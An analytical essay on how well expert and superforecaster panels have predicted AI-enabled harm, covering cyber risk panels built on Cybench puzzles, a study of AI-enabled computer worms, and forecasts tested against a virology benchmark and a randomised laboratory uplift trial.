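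Annual losses from a type of cybercrime are large and uncertain, so these results support estimating attackers, attempts, success and damage separately. They give less support for splitting the probability of success into many steps. Specialists may know roughly how often criminals get into small companies without knowing how often each technique works. SaferAI's rule is not to split a step when data exist on its outcome but not on the mechanisms behind it.

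*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Their estimates were more accurate and more consistent when they first considered a related event. This is a different kind of splitting, which uses the formula:

P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) + P(X | not Y) × P(not Y)

The result is a weighted average of two estimates of X, so errors don't compound as they do in a chain of five steps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether long chains are accurate.

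The number of attackers depends on what criminals decide to do. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of forecasts of other people's decisions. The researchers asked 96 people three questions, including whether British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first estimated the probability that she would call one, then estimated her chance of winning and the lowest chance of winning at which she would call it. The researchers combined the last two estimates using four rules.

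Three of the rules scored better than the direct forecasts. The fourth scored worse, because it treated an election as certain whenever the estimated chance of winning was above the minimum. Even with the better rules, about half of the forecasts scored worse than a constant answer of 50%. Some of the improvement probably came from making forecasts less extreme, since one of the successful rules can only give answers between 27% and 73%. The rules also tended to improve the scores of the worst forecasters and lower those of the best, which is discouraging for a method that relies on specialists.

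*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* notes that few studies have compared the two approaches directly, and that many of those split up trends in data instead of multiplying probabilities. It quotes a 2006 review saying that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the number of questions tires people out. Both problems could apply to SaferAI's ransomware model, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

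None of these experiments asked specialists about harm from AI, so real outcomes would be a better test. The methodology paper proposes publishing predictions before uplift trials begin. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware groups will each carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. The model is probably wrong if no such increase appears, but AI may not be the cause even if one does, because criminals' methods and the available AI models are changing at the same time.

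## Cyber specialists judging what benchmark tasks mean for attacks

A cyber risk model depends on specialists to judge how much criminals would gain from an AI model that can solve a given test task. The tasks have often come from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles of the kind that teams solve in competitions, covering areas such as cryptography, web security and computer forensics.

Cybench suits this purpose because each puzzle's difficulty can be measured by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from a few minutes to about a day. An analyst can tell experts that a model reliably solves puzzles that took the fastest team up to two hours, which is easier to picture than a score of 75%. When Murray and colleagues compared 24 cyber benchmarks for their ransomware study, they rejected most of the others, often because the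 tasks were multiple-choice questions or because AI models did the scoring.

First solve time predicts fairly well which puzzles a model can solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, solved about 99% of the puzzles with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of those with longer times. The measure is still noisy, because a puzzle can take a long time if it is tedious or depends on one obscure fact, and neither reveals much about a model's general skill.

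### The 2025 pilot

In Murray and colleagues' pilot scenario, criminals have already got into a large American company by sending an employee a carefully targeted email. The experts estimated the chance that the group then builds and deploys working malware, starting from the 25% baseline. They had to assume that the group could use the model without any safeguards and that the puzzle they were shown was the hardest one the model could solve.

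Of the twenty specialists invited, nine took part, and two of those left halfway. The other seven answered every question, but the researchers later excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. The raw table therefore has answers from only five people for the three hardest puzzles.

The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. For each of five puzzles, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a summary and write down a probability, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. They worked in two groups, and the organisers put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. These were the final answers:

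| First solve time of the hardest puzzle | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Models of the time could reliably solve puzzles that took up to about half an hour, and Murray and colleagues put the criminals' chance of success with such a model at 30% to 35%. For a model that solves all of Cybench, they put it at 40% to 65%. That second range is misleading because all five answers for the hardest puzzle lie outside it, although they average 58%. Group A thought that such a model would nearly triple the criminals' success rate, while Group B thought the rate would rise by about half.

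Most revisions were small. The experts left 10 of the 29 estimates in the raw table unchanged and moved another 12 by less than five points. The biggest change came on the easiest puzzle, where one expert went from 75% to 30% without recording a reason. On the fourth puzzle, a member of Group A went from 40% to 55%, close to the 60% the other two settled on. On the last puzzle, a member of Group B moved only from 37% to 38%. This expert wrote that the discussion was a reason to think less about a puzzle's difficulty and more about whether it was "representative of a real network environment".

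The average estimate didn't rise between the 42-minute puzzle and the two-hour one. One expert went down from 45% to 40%, explaining that the longer puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity. Strictly speaking, this is inconsistent, since a model whose limit is the harder puzzle should also be able to solve the easier one. But the expert was rejecting first solve time as a ranking of difficulty, which is reasonable. Other participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

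### Why the panel split

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Its members also thought the hardest puzzles came close to real malware work. Group B saw the puzzles as isolated exercises and thought real malware work was messier because many problems interact. Its members also thought few criminals know how to get the most out of a model.

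The format may have created part of this split, because the groups never heard each other's arguments. On the first puzzle, before any discussion of it, six of the seven experts gave estimates between 25% and 35%. On the second, all four members of Group A gave higher initial estimates than all three members of Group B. If the groups had been random and the earlier discussion had no effect, the chance of this would be about one in 35. But the organisers didn't assign people at random, and the first puzzle may have been too easy to reveal a disagreement that already existed.

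Some of the disagreement may also have been about the scenario. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had done so only once. Different assumptions about any of these could move an estimate by several points.

The two arguments are compatible, since Group A's is mostly about criminals and Group B's is mostly about puzzles. How much AI would help depends on why malware projects fail without it. If they usually fail because nobody in the group can write good enough code, Group A's figures are plausible. If security software usually catches the malware, or the group breaks up, a better programmer would make less difference. Police case files could show which kind of failure is more common.

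Group B's claim about puzzles is easier to check, because researchers could compare models' puzzle scores with their results on simulated networks such as AISI's cyber ranges. If the models that solve the hardest puzzles also complete the ranges, the puzzles are less isolated from real work than Group B thought. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on a real browser and a real operating system suggest that some models now have both kinds of skill, but the tests don't show how much a criminal group would benefit.

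An uplift trial would give the most direct evidence, and it could be small. Suppose researchers gave 25 teams a model that solves the hardest puzzle. Group A's estimate implies about 18 successes, and Group B's implies nine or ten. If the researchers decided in advance to favor Group A's estimate if at least 14 teams succeeded, they would pick the wrong estimate at most about one time in 20. The teams would need to be about as skilled as real criminals, and the researchers would need a realistic network for them to attack.

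Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of the same kind won't help. That seems right, because the experts agreed on what the model could do but not on what followed from it.

### Nine experts on ransomware

The panel in the later ransomware study had much more time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Following the IDEA protocol, each expert gave 50 estimates in each round, covering ten quantities and five test tasks. The experts made their estimates in their own time. Between the rounds, an online discussion was run by superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

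Such a panel demands experts' time, which limits what it can cover. These nine experts judged only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight attack scenarios, the study used AI models in place of experts.

The panel gave these reasons for and against a large effect at different points in an attack:

| What the experts estimated | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
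|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | Newcomers could start from old ransomware code that is already public | One established operation asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and newcomers who work alone lack a name that victims recognise as a credible threat |
| Attempts per group | AI saves time on the slowest technical work | More attacks attract more attention |
| Getting into the network | The hardest test tasks closely resemble this step | The easier tasks would provide hardly any help |
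| Moving through the network | A model could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Getting paid | A model could help criminals who write poor English | Payment often depends on company policy, and the police have professional negotiators |

Many of the objections concern money, trust, policing and company policy, which hacking puzzles don't test. Getting paid was one of the steps the experts disagreed about most, and many found it hard to judge from a model's puzzle results. One argument was that older models learned mainly from general text, so a model that was good at coding was usually good at persuasion too. Newer training puts more weight on technical problems, so a model can now be excellent at code without being much better at writing.

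The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of groups, than for probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the test task got harder. Murray and colleagues note that arithmetic may partly explain this. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can make success at most 1.67 times as likely, but no similar limit applies to the number of criminals. Whatever its cause, the spread affects the estimate of total harm because the risk model multiplies these factors. Two experts who expect 220 and 1,000 groups will differ more about annual harm than two who put a step's chance of success at 60% and 90%.

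Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert always gave wider ranges when further from the group, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts evidently did much more than others to allow for the possibility that their colleagues were right.

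This is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The whole group could be wrong, and an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be confident and to disagree with them. The measure can also be high because an expert who expects a very large number of attackers will be far from the average and will probably give a wide range, whether or not she has thought about anyone else's view. Scores on calibration questions would be better evidence of which experts to trust.

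Small panels are also sensitive to mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for a quantity and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every task even as difficulty increased, which might reflect fatigue or a considered view that the factor doesn't depend on AI. The nine experts have equal influence on the simulated total, so one expert's mistake affects a ninth of the results.

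Applying the estimates to a real model introduces another error. Sonnet 4.5's overall score suggested that it could solve puzzles with first solve times of up to 45 minutes. But the panel had judged only five Cybench puzzles, and the hardest of these within the model's reach had a first solve time of 11 minutes. Murray and colleagues therefore used the estimates for that puzzle, which probably understated the uplift the panel would have estimated for Sonnet 4.5.

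### GovAI's study of worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without its creator having to break into each one. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that destroy or lock data. They estimate that in 2017 one such worm, WannaCry, caused about $1 billion in damage and another, NotPetya, about $10 billion.

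Individual hackers often released worms until about 2005, when better security made large attacks too difficult for them. The 2017 worms relied on attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call code of this quality an "elite exploit". They argue that writing it is the hardest part of making a damaging worm, so AI that helped more people write it would remove the main obstacle.

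They asked for conditional forecasts, but based them on an imagined trial result instead of a benchmark task. In the trial, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers with access to leading AI models develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, respondents also assumed that anyone could download the AI and use it without safeguards. The trial result is much closer to the harm than a solved puzzle is, so it leaves respondents less to infer. But nobody has run the trial, so someone still has to judge whether a real model would produce that result.

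Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. Eight cyber experts and 13 superforecasters responded in the first wave, in July and August 2025, although two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In the second wave, that winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts responded. Respondents read a 16-page briefing and did not discuss their answers, so this was a survey rather than a Delphi study. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the study, so they may have been sympathetic to its argument.

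The median answers for 2026, from the first wave, were:

| | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the AI capability | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with the AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

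The two groups disagree about how likely a disaster is, but both think the capability would roughly triple the likelihood. There was one $10 billion worm between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 6% a year, which is some support for the superforecasters' baseline.

The baselines for total damage are much less believable. Halstead and Righetti estimate that major worms have caused about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009, and they call the respondents' far higher figures implausible. Very small probabilities may explain much of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total. An answer of 0.01% would have added a tenth as much.

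Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model from attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage per attack. They gave a 4% chance that at least one experienced criminal group would be willing to release such a worm in a given year if it could, while the median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. Criminals who want ransom money have good reasons to avoid the attention that a global worm brings, but there are hundreds of these groups, and it would take only one reckless group to release it.

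Despite this, the totals from the risk model were mostly within a factor of ten of each other. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because only the probability of an attack could differ between respondents, and that can't exceed 100%. Halstead and Righetti hadn't asked respondents about damage, so they applied their own range of $1 billion to $150 billion to everyone's estimates. If one person's answers imply a 20% chance of an attack and another's imply 100%, their totals differ only by a factor of five, however much they disagree about who would attack.

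### Disagreement over release policy

Respondents also compared three ways a company could release an AI model with this capability: letting anyone download it at once, keeping it on the company's own servers with safeguards, or giving selected defenders unrestricted access for four months before letting everyone download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either of the two more cautious policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

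The respondents said safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because sophisticated groups could get around them or steal the model. Many doubted that four months would give defenders enough time, and some thought the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

The doubts about four months are understandable because AI can help software companies find flaws and write patches (updates that fix them), but users still have to install the patches. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software, it takes between two weeks and three months for 90% of patches to be installed. If it takes three months, defenders would have only one month to find the flaws and write the patches. They therefore expect a new model to increase the risk for the first few weeks or months after release, but think it could either raise or lower the risk in the long run.

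Even a careful study can miss a route to harm. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that adapt after release, so their figures do not estimate the risk from all worms. They warned that such worms might not need elite exploits and could become a danger sooner. In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto built a prototype that uses AI to target known flaws, and it spread across a test network with no human help, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). The prototype ran only in an isolated virtual environment. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* explains that it can learn as it spreads, whereas older worms could only follow their designer's instructions.

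### What the attacks of autumn 2026 show

Models now solve all of Cybench, so the pilot's top condition has been met, at least for criminals who can get unrestricted use of such a model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

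The rise is in the direction the specialists expected. It fits best with the ransomware panel's argument that AI would save criminals time and so let them attack more often. The agency's remark about good security practice gives some support to Group B's doubt that puzzle-solving would greatly improve an attacker's odds against a real company. But neither point is strong evidence, because the pilot's experts estimated something that attack reports don't measure.

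The specialists estimated how often criminals succeed at one step of an attack, after getting into the network. Suppose criminals used to reach that step 1,000 times a year and succeeded 250 times. They would succeed 500 times if AI doubled their success rate, or if it doubled the number of attempts and the success rate stayed at 25%. Someone who sees only the successful attacks can't distinguish the two cases, and companies often don't notice or report the failures. The 25% baseline was also a forecast, and nobody has measured it.

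A criminal with a cheap open model may also get less help from AI than the pilot's experts assumed, while one with resold access to a leading model may get much more. The experts assumed that the hardest puzzle the model could solve was one that took the best team five and a half hours. A model that solves every puzzle in Cybench may be able to do far harder things, which Cybench cannot measure. The pilot's estimates can therefore no longer distinguish between leading models, since every model that solves all the puzzles gets the same estimate of 40% to 65%.

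Over the same period, defenders gained access to the same AI, which would hide some of the uplift. Investigators also began looking harder for signs of AI, so some of the reported rise could come from better detection.

The worm forecasts are even harder to check. The experts gave a 41% chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 if the condition was met, so even then a year without one would hardly count against them. Halstead and Righetti did not think the condition had been met when they published, because Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits than its predecessors, was not publicly available without strong safeguards. They couldn't rule out that an unrestricted version would meet it.

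Security companies could provide a better test of the pilot, because they see some attacks fail. They would need to count the break-ins in which criminals tried to deploy malware, record how many attempts succeeded, and find out which AI the criminals had used. If criminals made 100 such attempts with a model that solves the hardest puzzle, Group A would expect about 72 to succeed and Group B about 38.

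## Biology specialists tested against a laboratory trial

Forecasts about cybercrime are hard to check because few people count failed attacks. In biology, researchers have checked two sets of forecasts, one about when AI models would match top virologists on a written test and one about the result of a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Specialists did badly on both, underestimating how quickly test scores would rise and overestimating how much practical help the models would give.

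### A forecast tied to a virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop it. In its hardest format, each question lists between four and ten statements, and a correct answer must pick out every true statement and no false one. A random guess on a question with five statements would be right about one time in 32. Virologists average about 22%, even when they have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

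Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used the test in conditional forecasts. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026.

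The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. If each event killed the minimum of 100,000 people, that increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

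The 1.5% looks odd next to the median expert's estimate for another scenario, a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. The VCT is a proxy for this kind of practical ability, so one would expect a good score to be less alarming than the ability itself. The experts seem to have made no allowance for the inference gap. They may have thought that a high score also meant more help for trained scientists, and medians from 46 people could easily differ by 0.25 percentage points by chance. Still, the two figures give no sign that the experts thought a model could pass the test without being much use in a laboratory.

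The experts estimated that two kinds of safeguard together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario, lowering the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI companies would have to keep their models on their own servers and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions), and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. The experts were told to assume these measures were in place, so their estimate is little evidence of how well companies would carry them out.

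Most respondents thought AI would not match the top team on the VCT until after 2030. Williams and colleagues ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on many other tests.

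After April 2025, the survey, taken literally, implied an annual risk of 1.5%, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of releasing one model. A respondent who had expected the result in the 2030s would take its early arrival as a sign that AI in general was advancing quickly, and would raise their estimate of the risk for 2028 partly because of what later models might do. Measuring how much a model with a high score helps a person do laboratory work required a trial with people in a laboratory.

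### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have internet access with AI tools blocked.

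Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, formed the core of a workflow for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

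These are the success rates, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The first row, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main result, is based on nine people, four with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

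The trial was too small because its designers had underestimated how hard the tasks were. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. With a true baseline of 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling.

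On the cell-growing task, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% against 62%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is one of several comparisons, and excluding dropouts can unbalance randomized groups. The researchers also split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

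After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85% probability that the effect was positive. This suggests that mid-2025 models gave the average novice some help but probably didn't triple their chance of success.

### A large effect on computer-based tasks

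Much the same models made a large difference on written and programming tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI.

Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but describe it as "4.16 times more accurate", a phrase others have repeated. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, which is still far above anything in the laboratory trial.

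The contrast is sharpest on the VCT, where novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the virologists' 22%. In Active Site's laboratory trial, similar novices using similar models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people using Google and YouTube.

In the computer-based study, ten people did the written tasks, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, so the results depend on a few individuals. A few participants also found some test questions online. Neither problem looks big enough to explain a threefold difference.

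Novices scored lower with AI on only one of the eight sets, a long design problem in virology, and this exception may help to explain the laboratory result. They scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helps mainly by finding the right information, which the paper had already supplied. In the laboratory, participants in both groups could find published protocols and watch people carry them out, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

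The novices also used AI badly. On one molecular biology test they scored 25% with AI, while the best model scored 49% on its own. Even when they said they were 100% confident, they were correct only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without. Someone answering a written question can do better by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice has to carry out the advice, notice when it fails and describe the failure well enough to get better advice.

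The UK AI Security Institute has also found large effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Although the institute tested feasibility in a real laboratory, the result is about writing a protocol, so it is consistent with the computer-based study. The institute has also said that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Some of Active Site's novices succeeded too, but more than half of those who did had no AI, so such successes show little about whether AI helped unless there is a comparison group.

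### What 77 forecasters expected

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

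| | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help, and all three overestimated how well novices would do.

The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the truth in both columns. Their mistake was mostly about novices, nearly a third of whom they expected to succeed with the internet alone. They expected AI to raise that success rate by only a third, which is close to the ratio of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. This comparison is rough, because a ratio of two medians isn't the same as the ratio a typical virologist had in mind. The superforecasters were much more accurate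 on the baseline and expected AI to double the success rate, but it isn't obvious that they were more accurate about how much AI adds.

The virologists may have forgotten how hard they found the work as beginners, or they may have been thinking of the students they see, who can ask a supervisor for help. Expert consultation had also led the trial's designers to expect too much, so the same mistake may have affected both the trial's design and the virologists' judgments.

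### Scoring the forecasts

Parry and colleagues also scored each respondent on 12 questions that the trial had answered. They used "s-scores", which compare a forecaster's quantiles with the true value and reward forecasts that are both accurate and informative. A common rule of this type gives each quantile a penalty. If an expert states a value q for the quantile at level r, and the truth is x, then:

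penalty = r × (x − q) if the truth is above q

penalty = (1 − r) × (q − x) if the truth is below q

For a median, r is 0.5, so the penalty is half the distance from the truth. A median of 40% for the model group would receive a penalty of 17.4 points, and one of 16% would receive 5.4. For a 95% quantile, the penalty per point is 19 times as large when the truth is above the quantile as when it is below. This discourages narrow intervals, but needlessly wide intervals also increase the penalty. Cooke's statistical accuracy, by contrast, does not depend on the size of a miss.

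The 15 best scorers among the 77 participants were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If all 77 had been equally likely to reach the top 15, the chance of no virologist doing so would be about one in 65.

This result is suggestive, but the 12 questions all concerned one trial, so a forecaster who overrated novices would have been wrong about many of them. Any forecaster who habitually gives low numbers would have done well, since the results were low. On the main outcome, none of Parry and colleagues' tests found a significant difference between the groups. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents, the order of the three groups stayed the same in just over three-quarters of the samples. The result supports including superforecasters on a biology panel, but it is too weak to justify leaving out the virologists.

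### Small changes to a very uncertain risk

The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them learned the trial result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 best scorers it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

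A small revision is reasonable because much of the risk doesn't involve novices. The survey's definition included accidental releases, and trained scientists and state programmes don't need a chatbot to teach them basic techniques.

The disagreement between respondents was much larger than any of these changes. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The people who predicted the trial well disagreed nearly as much as everyone else, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%. If the disagreement came from different views about how much AI helps novices, their estimates of outbreak risk should have been more distinctive. Most of it must therefore be about other things that a trial of novices will not settle, perhaps how many people would want to cause an epidemic or how often laboratories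 have accidents.

Respondents also considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk about doubled, to 0.7%. If half of the model group succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. Between 5% and 50%, each extra percentage point of success added roughly 0.02 percentage points of risk. A developer could start from that slope to turn a trial result into an estimate of harm, though it is based on medians and individual answers varied widely.

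The two surveys produced similar estimates of the risk. In the first, experts put it at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. In the second, the estimate was 1.3% if half of the novices completed the core tasks. The conditions aren't identical, and the same institute ran both surveys, but specialists seem fairly consistent about how much risk practical ability would create. The earlier link, from a test score to practical ability, is the doubtful one.

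The first panel's reasoning implied a risk of about 1.5% once AI passed the VCT threshold. AI had already passed it when the second panel answered, but that panel put the risk at 0.3%. The second panel had a different mix of members, and they may have been counting on safeguards. Even so, the 1.5% seems to have been a poor predictor of what a panel would believe once AI had passed the test.

### Two errors that can hide each other

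The two mistakes push an estimate of harm in opposite directions. Consider an invented expert who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match top virologists in time to matter, that the annual risk would then be 1.5%, and that it would otherwise be 0.17%. Her overall estimate is:

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17% = 0.3%

Her estimate should jump to 1.5% when AI passes the test early, then fall most of the way back if she learns that passing means little for novices in a laboratory. Someone who asked only for her overall estimate at the beginning and the end would see 0.3% both times and might conclude that she had understood the problem all along. Asking for the conditional forecasts separately exposes both errors.

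Specialists may have made these errors because they judge AI as they would judge a person. A virologist who can say why an experiment failed has usually spent years in the lab, so among people a high VCT score indicates practical skill. A model can learn the answers from text without that experience. Anyone who treats the test as a measure of lab experience will expect AI to struggle with it, and will also expect a model that passes it to be as useful as an experienced colleague.

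This is a guess, and the pattern rests on only two results, one test and one trial, from panels that were only partly comparable. Superforecasters also made both mistakes, though their error on the trial was smaller, so the cause can't be specific to biologists. The forecasters were predicting the effect of models that are now well over a year old, so a second trial with newer models could also show that their predictions were only premature.

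### Tacit knowledge or bad advice

Biologists disagree about why the novices got so little help from AI. Some point to tacit knowledge, the skill and intuition that come from practice and are hard to put into words. On this view, AI can recite a protocol but can't teach the hands-on skill needed to carry it out, so better models would change little. Others think the models of 2025 gave poor advice.

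In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about takes years. They think people who find tacit knowledge reassuring usually treat the basic techniques as if they were as hard to learn as this kind of diagnosis.

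The trial gives the specialists some support. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the novices who had only the internet managed it. On each of the harder tasks, fewer than one in five novices in either group succeeded. Perhaps eight weeks is long enough to learn simple skills but too short to learn to combine them.

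The best evidence on bad advice comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It examined the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones.

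By the new count, 17 of the 77 never requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). Of the 65 people who failed, 31 made a mistake that good advice could have prevented, and only 17 had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

If all 60 who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. It also covers only one of three core tasks, and the other two would still have stopped most people.

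Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. SecureBio has long warned about this risk and helped build the test that the trial seemed to call into question, so it has some stake in the result. But the counts come from notebooks and would be hard to slant. They make it risky to assume the 2025 result still holds.

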